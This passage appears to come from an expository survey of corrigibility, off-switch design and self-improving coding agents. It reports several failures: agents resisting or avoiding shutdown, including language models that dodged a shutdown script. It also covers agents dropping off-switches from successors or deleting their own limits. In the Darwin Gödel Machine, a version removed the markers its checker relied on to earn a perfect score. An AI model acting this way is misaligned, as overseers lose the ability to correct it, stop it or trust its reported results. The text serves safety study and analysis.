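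The method also reduces performance. An excellent timetable that the starting distribution would produce once in a billion tries becomes at most ten times as likely, so the agent will almost never find it. Designers can lower q to make such plans more likely, but this raises the limit on the probability of harmful plans by the same factor. With q at one in a million, the agent at the junction always causes a collision. The method therefore best suits tasks where ordinary good performance is enough, and it gives up much of what people might want from a system more capable than themselves.

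An agent that can modify itself may also remove the limit, as the delivery robot deleted the rule against bridges. The agent with the rare collision would choose a power of 200 over 50, because its expected proxy utility is more than 0.999 at 200 and 0.900 at 50.

Designers could instead change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the agent can reach the best state if its proxy always tracks the attributes whose changes currently matter most and least, while the others stay fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on intended utility, and designers who could do that would have little need for a proxy. It is more practical to use several proxies at once and require good results on all of them. This would prevent the collision if at least one proxy assigned it the correct utility, but not if they all had the same gap.

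Neth's most modest proposal is to optimise the best available proxy, watch the results, and stop when things get worse. People can often tell whether things are getting better or worse without being able to write down what they value. But the method works only if the decline is gradual enough to notice and the damage done by then is reversible, whereas a train crash is sudden and can't be undone. The method also assumes that the agent will let people switch it off.

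## An off-switch and an agent unsure of its utility function

By default, an agent has a reason not to let people switch it off or correct it. A robot delivers nothing while it is off, and the chess program that counted wins valued a corrected utility function at 3.3 and its present one at 6. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its designers' corrections in spite of such reasons. They study the crudest correction, a button that shuts the agent down, and look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

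1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds new agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it maximises its normal utility function.

They found no utility function that meets all five.

### Paying the agent for being switched off

The simplest off-switch design gives the agent a fixed utility for shutting down when its button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its normal work, and there is a 1/2 chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent's expected utility is 7, and it would give up as much as 3 to block the button for good. If shutting down is worth 15, its expected utility is 12.5, and it would give up as much as 2.5 to make sure the button is pressed. If it cannot reach the button itself,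 it might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

A value of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to the button, and Soares and colleagues use a version that adjusts the payment to the agent's prospects. Let a be the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, U_N its normal utility function, and U_S a utility function that rewards a safe shutdown. The agent gets U_N if nobody presses and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

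f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss. The second subtracts whatever it expects to gain by shutting down. Its expected utility is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, the agent leaves the button alone because it expects 10 if it does and 9 if it gives up 1 to block the button. After a press, nothing it does can change f(a), so it maximises U_S and shuts down.

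### Why successors lose the button

Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires an agent with such a switch to want to keep it even if it can modify itself. The formula fails this test. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the button costs it 0.01 of normal utility, and that machines that keep running after a press would be a disaster by U_S:

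| | Machines ignore the button | Machines obey the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 9.99 |
| U_S if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Adjustment f | 1,010 | 9.99 |
| Total if nobody presses | 10 | 9.99 |
| Total if somebody presses | 10 | 9.99 |

The agent leaves the button out. A worse disaster would not change this decision, because the adjustment would grow by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to the agent's own code. If the shutdown routine uses any useful memory or computing time, the first version that can delete it gains by doing so, and later versions have no reason to put it back.

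The formula can also reward the agent for being switched off after bad news. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads whenever there is no press, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and collects 10 in compensation on tails. Soares and colleagues think a different treatment of the conditional probabilities might fix this fault. They are less hopeful about the problem with successors, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent.

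Armstrong later extended indifference from shutdown to a change of goals. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), an agent that switches from utility function u to v receives

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

from then on, so it neither resists the switch nor seeks it. The chess program would value its correction at 6, the same as staying as it is. But until the correction arrives, it would give up anything its later self will value for the slightest gain now. If its designers were about to make it care about giving beginners interesting games, it would drive every beginner away today for one more win.

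### An agent that learns what to value

Designers could instead leave the utility function open. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the agent's history. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the first sum runs over histories h and the second over the utility functions U in the pool. A correction from the designers is then evidence, and it changes what the agent pursues without any change to its program.

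The designers still have to write P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about utility, and the agent has no way to learn that this rule is wrong. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the designers tell the agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The agent wants to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It resists attempts to switch it off and stop it drugging people, because it was never uncertain whether satisfaction was the right goal.

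People's actions may also reveal less than designers hope. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit for cases where the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose a robot considers goals A and B equally likely and sees someone take the single best action for A, which is also one of two actions tied for best for B. Even if the person never makes mistakes, the robot's probability for A rises only to 2/3.

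An agent that can choose what to find out may steer what it learns. Armstrong describes an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is right. If it asks, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it should ask. But a small mistake in the expected-utility formula makes it judge its later acts by its present mixed values. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths 1.5, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. That is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so it doesn't ask.

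Even with the corrected formula, the agent can gain by avoiding the question. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves the agent evenly split and is still worth 1.5. Armstrong's remedy is to require that the agent already value whatever it can predict it will come to value. Given any fact, the probability it expects to assign later to a utility function must equal the one it assigns now, whatever it does in between. Under this condition, an agent that foresees "cake" already counts only cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking. Armstrong admits that it is unclear how to build such an agent. An agent that violates the condition might question people when they are tired, or choose examples that lead them to the answer it wants.

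### When the robot waits for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty can give a robot a positive reason to keep its off-switch. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but does not know what the action is worth to them. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the robot gains information from the human's decision without losing any utility. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

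People make mistakes, however. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability q. Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Waiting is worth

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

If p is at least a half, the robot waits only if q is at most 1 − p:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which it waits |
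|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting beats the next best option by

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's decisions track what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if lightning, not a person, hit the switch.

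In the model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A human who misjudges 27 per cent of actions worth +1 or −1 misjudges only about 5 per cent of those worth +3 or −3. This makes the robot more willing to wait when the stakes are high, provided people can see what is at stake. An engineer who overlooks a subtle fault in code may be just as likely to overlook it when it is dangerous.

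In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has many actions to choose from. Their robot can learn about its objective only from the human at the switch, and they warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even a robot with the right aims to resist shutdown.

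### Confidence in the wrong answer

The robot stops waiting when its confidence is high enough, whether or not that confidence is justified. Suppose a bad prior has led it to put p at 0.99, but the action is bad. Acting at once loses 1 unit of utility, while waiting for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time would have lost 0.05 on average. If the robot reconsiders after someone switches it off, it still gives the action an 84 per cent chance of being good, because it considers a human error more likely than a bad action.

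Consulting several people could make the robot willing to wait again. If three people each err independently 5 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong in only 0.7 per cent of cases, which is below the 1 per cent the robot tolerates. But adding people does not help if none of the robot's hypotheses is true.

Carey (2017) constructs examples of this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general setting of the off-switch game, a robot works for a human whose reward function it has to infer. In Carey's main example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

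In one case in ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot is as uncertain about θ as it should be, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It takes that action whatever the human orders, because no value of θ that it considers would make an order against it sensible. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of the time, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up.

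A shutdown button makes no difference as long as the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers hard-wire obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does not take it, for an average of 0.9. This protection disappears if the robot can take a route on which the button does not work. A large reward for shutting down makes both the faulty robot and the sound one stop, so nobody gains anything. If the designers instead compensate the robot for shutting down once it reaches the button, the faulty robot lets people stop it when avoiding the button would leave it even slightly worse off, but escapes when avoiding it would bring even a slight gain.

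Carey also shows how a robot can pass a test of its model and still act badly. In one proposal, the robot obeys for a trial period and acts on its own judgement only if it has predicted the human's choices well. Suppose its list of actions merges a good action and a bad one into one entry. It predicts the human's choice of that entry perfectly, passes the test, and from then on always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore every later order to shut down.

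He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough to verify separately and should work even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove the mechanism and some reason to keep it. The indifferent agent had no reason to keep it.

### Whether a confident agent should obey

There is a case for letting the robot ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others showed in 2017 that a robot can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on the preferences it infers than by following orders. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their result and concludes that blind obedience is not optimal for an agent with a good model.

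That is true of an agent with a good model, but designers cannot be sure they have built one. If the robot that puts p at 0.99 is right to be so confident, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, acting at once gains 0.04 per decision over waiting. If its confidence is baseless and the action is bad, acting at once loses 0.95. Designers who think the second case has more than about a 4 per cent chance should want the robot to keep waiting. The robot won't reach that conclusion itself, because its 0.99 already includes all the doubt it has. The case for overriding people is therefore weakest in a new system whose errors nobody has found yet, which is also where an off-switch matters most.

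### An agent that does not compare long and short histories

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that accepts shutdown no matter how confident it is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem that motivates Thornley's proposal. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its off-switch from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press.

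Thornley's remedy is to give the agent no preference either way. It prefers ten parcels by evening to nine by evening, and three by noon to two by noon, but it has no preference between any history that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening. This differs from indifference. An indifferent agent would choose the evening if someone added one more parcel to it, whereas Thornley's agent would still have no preference. Its preferences are incomplete, so it violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose it can block the button at the cost of one parcel:

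| | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels if it stops at noon | 3 | 2 |
| Parcels if it runs until evening | 10 | 9 |
| Chance that it runs until evening | 50% | 99% |
| Expected parcels | 6.5 | 8.93 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each trajectory length is and compares the options at each length separately. It would lose a parcel at either length by blocking the button, so it doesn't block it.

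This works only if the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown. The rule also seems to give it no reason to build the button into a successor, if leaving the button out saves effort at every length. The agent also has to keep its incomplete preferences as it becomes more capable. According to the argument from sure losses, it would eventually complete them, so the proposal needs something like Bales's reply that agents can be capable and still depart from the theory in such ways.

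Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the agent perform worse. For example, a robot that follows Thornley's rule and stops at noon on 999 days out of 1,000 may still load its van for a full day, because it ignores how rare full days are.

Designers also have to train agents to have such preferences. Thornley and his collaborators give an agent less reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen, so that it learns to choose lengths at random. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how systems respond to shutdown, cites an April 2026 paper by Cullen, Thornley and others that extends this work to language models.

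Thorstad also questions the theorem's assumption that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. But a dog that expects the order could learn to stay out of earshot, so the agent also needs a reason not to avoid being asked.

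### What other recent proposals assume

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) reverses the third requirement by making shutdown the agent's only final goal. If such an agent escapes control, it switches itself off, which warns its designers that it has become dangerously capable. This assumes the agent finds it easier to reach the switch than to frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson discuss that danger and consider it less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

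*Corrigibility Transformation* gives a method for modifying any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown without seeking it. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates. Unlike the off-switch game, the method does not assume that the agent already wants to maximise a human's utility, so a bad goal stays in force until people notice that it is bad.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent distinct utilities for deferring to people, preserving access to the switch and telling the truth, all separate from its utility for the task. No gain on the task can outweigh them. The designers have to specify these safety utilities correctly, but not everything people want. The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An agent can obey every order to stop and still do more harm than good if people fail to give the order in time.

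*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) returns to a robot that serves preferences it has to learn, and combines this with incomplete preferences and with utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. One of its conditions is that people's preferences between tasks and their preferences about shutdown do not depend on each other. Someone who wants the delivery robot off when it heads for the bridge and on when it takes the detour does not seem to meet that condition.

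Evidence about how current systems respond to shutdown is limited. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the models were instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown altogether once the instructions explained how to comply.

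These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish a task under unclear instructions. They fit the view that clear instructions work on current models, but the task was harmless and the models had little to lose by stopping.

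## A coding agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a working program that repeatedly rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and instead judge rewrites by the program's scores on programming benchmarks.

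The program is a coding agent made up of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. The model stays fixed and only the code changes. At the start, the model has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

### How the system tests and keeps its versions

The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and begins each round by choosing one as a parent. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to produce a new version. The new version attempts at least ten tasks, and up to 200 if it does well. It enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Versions with high scores and few children are the most likely to become parents, but every version in the archive has some chance.

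After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Human programmers might have made many of the system's changes to its own code. For example, it learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

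Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts missing. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive matters most because it kept two versions that scored worse than their parents but were ancestors of the best SWE-bench version. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both, and so would the realistic chess program, unless its model predicted the later gains.

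Letting improved versions make the next edits, which is self-improvement in the strict sense, adds 11 points on SWE-bench. It also seems to make the edits more reliable. In the complete system, 51.3 per cent of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every edit. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the complete system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

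The gains carry over to some other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the best SWE-bench version scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent. But the best Polyglot version, which the system had selected for its results with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the original by only about one point with either of two Claude models. Some of that version's changes may have made up for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

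### A perfect score without a repair

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce false claims of tool use. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code add markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. Each version attempted three tasks and received an average score between 0 and 2. It could earn up to 1 point for avoiding false claims and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

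In 150 rounds, the system found a version that scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Earlier versions in its lineage had tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault, because it had removed the markers that the checking program looked for, against its instructions.

The score was the faulty input because it measured only what a record contained, while Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had really used a tool. Similarly, an agent with a delusion box may score its screen instead of the lamp. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agent, but the agent could still edit the code that produced the markers. This kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not hide the program. A log kept by the computer that runs the tools, out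 of the agent's reach, would have been harder to defeat.

The system may not have intended to cheat. Comments in the edited code describe a change to a more structured log format, and the language model may have proposed the edit for that reason. Selection would favour the edit either way, because the high score makes the faulty version a likely parent. A longer search also makes such an error more likely to appear. If one edit in a hundred happens to disable a check, the chance of at least one such edit is about 10 per cent in ten rounds and 78 per cent in 150.

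### What takes the place of a utility function

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the benchmark score serves as a proxy for utility. The machine has no explicit utility function or prior, and it does not calculate the expected utility of a rewrite. The language model's training makes some edits more likely than others, and in this way resembles the starting probabilities of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues study.

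The marker experiment therefore supports the parts of the theory that depend only on selection. As at the railway junction, the score ranked a bad outcome highest, and the system reached it by trial and error, without calculating expected utilities.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for claims that depend on foresight. An expected-utility agent protects its utility function because it predicts what it would do with a different one. No version of the Darwin Gödel Machine makes such a prediction. The scoring rule, the archive and the method of choosing parents are outside the code the system can edit, so the experiment cannot show whether such a system would resist a correction to its scoring rule.

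### Selecting on a limited number of tests

Even a score that measures the right thing can mislead if the system uses too few tests to select versions. Suppose that 80 versions would each solve 20 per cent of tasks in the long run. If each version attempts 60 tasks, the best score will be about 33 per cent on average, through luck alone. With 200 tasks each, it will be about 27 per cent. This kind of luck is too small to explain the rise to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, but it may account for part of the gain on Polyglot. The best version there solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks that the system used for selection and 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the original scored about 14 per cent on both.

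Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study when an agent that changes how it learns can still generalise from a limited sample. Their agent has a class of rules for labelling examples. It chooses one rule from the class, and it can also replace the class. It makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, given the evidence it has. The examples are independent draws from one fixed source.

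They measure the capacity of a class by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Let G contain every rule in every class that the agent could reach through its own changes. According to their Theorem 1, G is learnable for every possible source of examples if and only if there is a finite number K such that

VC(G) ≤ K.

G is learnable if, for any accuracy and confidence the designers ask for, some fixed number of examples is enough for every source. No such number exists if the VC dimension of G is infinite.

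Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that labels numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree. Polynomials of degree d can label any d + 1 different numbers in every possible way, so their VC dimension is d + 1. Suppose the agent has 20 examples whose labels come from coin tosses, and it raises the degree as long as its fit does not get worse. It labels all 20 correctly by degree 19 at the latest, but it is still right only half the time on new examples. If the degree were limited to 3 and the agent had 10,000 examples, even the best-fitting polynomial would label barely more than half of them correctly, so the agent would not mistake coin tosses for a pattern.

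Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately is not enough. A class with a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent free to move among about a million such classes could fit every possible labelling of 20 examples. This matters for a coding agent because each of its versions is a single program, but it may be able to reach an enormous number of them.

Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new class must lie within a set of rules that the designers fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is at most K, and the agent's error on separate validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε bounds, with high probability, the gap between validation error and true error for every rule in the set, and τ is the smallest improvement the designers will accept.

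Suppose ε is 0.05, τ is 0.01 and the current version's validation error is 0.40. A new version then needs a validation error of 0.29 or less. The true error is at least 0.35 for the current version and at most 0.34 for the new one, so switching lowers the true error by at least 0.01.

This guarantee requires a lot of data. With n validation examples and a permitted failure probability of δ, ε is roughly proportional to

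√[(K + ln(1/δ)) / n].

If the constant of proportionality is 1, K is 10 and δ is 0.05, then 200 examples give an ε of about 0.25. A new version would have to cut its error by more than 50 percentage points, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench over its entire run. With 10,000 examples, the required cut is about 7 points.

Theorem 1 applies a standard result from learning theory to the set of everything the agent can reach. It does not establish that real agents will lose the ability to generalise, and Wang and colleagues accept that large neural networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that an agent will increase its capacity without limit assumes that its utility function explicitly rewards capacity.

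Wang and colleagues' conditions would not have stopped the version that removed the markers. It would probably score 2.0 on new tasks too, so its score generalises well but measures the wrong thing. More tests reduce the influence of luck but do not correct this. The guarantee also fails if the agent can change the conditions, and they leave open how to prevent that.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the same three researchers, includes a small experiment on synthetic data. One classifier stopped training at a fixed limit, and another did 2.4 times as much updating. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second, but the reported ranges of ±0.034 and ±0.037 overlap. Both classifiers used the same class of rules, so the experiment concerns longer training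 and does not test the theorem about growing capacity.

### Self-improving systems in 2026

Some newer systems are designed to make the selection score harder to manipulate. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that carries out AI research tasks. The agent sees one score while it works, but AIDE² selects versions by a second score, calculated on data hidden from the agent. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used for selection.

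Coding agents often raise a score without improving the result it is meant to measure. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who found this in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8 per cent of attempts at algorithmic problems. Srikanth and colleagues tested their own agents for this on 38 cases, and the rate fell from 55 per cent for the original agent to 32 per cent for the final version. The drop is encouraging because AIDE² did not select for it, but it amounts to only about nine cases, and the team could not identify which rewrites caused it.

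The final version of the agent also patched a scoring script that had crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But someone has to read the code to tell this repair from the removal of the markers, because a higher score would not show the difference.

Other systems use fewer tests because testing every version takes a lot of computing. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) replaces the benchmark test of each edit with a language model's pairwise judgements. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) has agents inspect the code of several changes and combine the compatible ones, without using task scores to choose. These methods may save a great deal of computing, but the model's judgement becomes the proxy, and it may favour edits that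 only look useful.

According to Srikanth and colleagues, developers already use AI agents extensively in AI research and development, for example to engineer machine-learning models and to speed up code for graphics processors.

It is less clear whether self-improving systems also become better at improving themselves. A version that writes better code may still choose its next changes badly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore takes a version's descendants into account when it guides the search. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it can also edit the procedure that proposes its edits. Procedures it developed while reviewing papers and designing robot rewards helped it produce better agents for grading mathematics. The paper does not claim that improvement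 accelerates, and its main experiments keep the tests and the method of choosing parents fixed.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved version of their agent was better than the engineers' agent at directing self-improvement. Each agent directed the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps, all from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved version and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. With so few runs, they could not tell which was better, and they say a conclusive comparison would cost too much.
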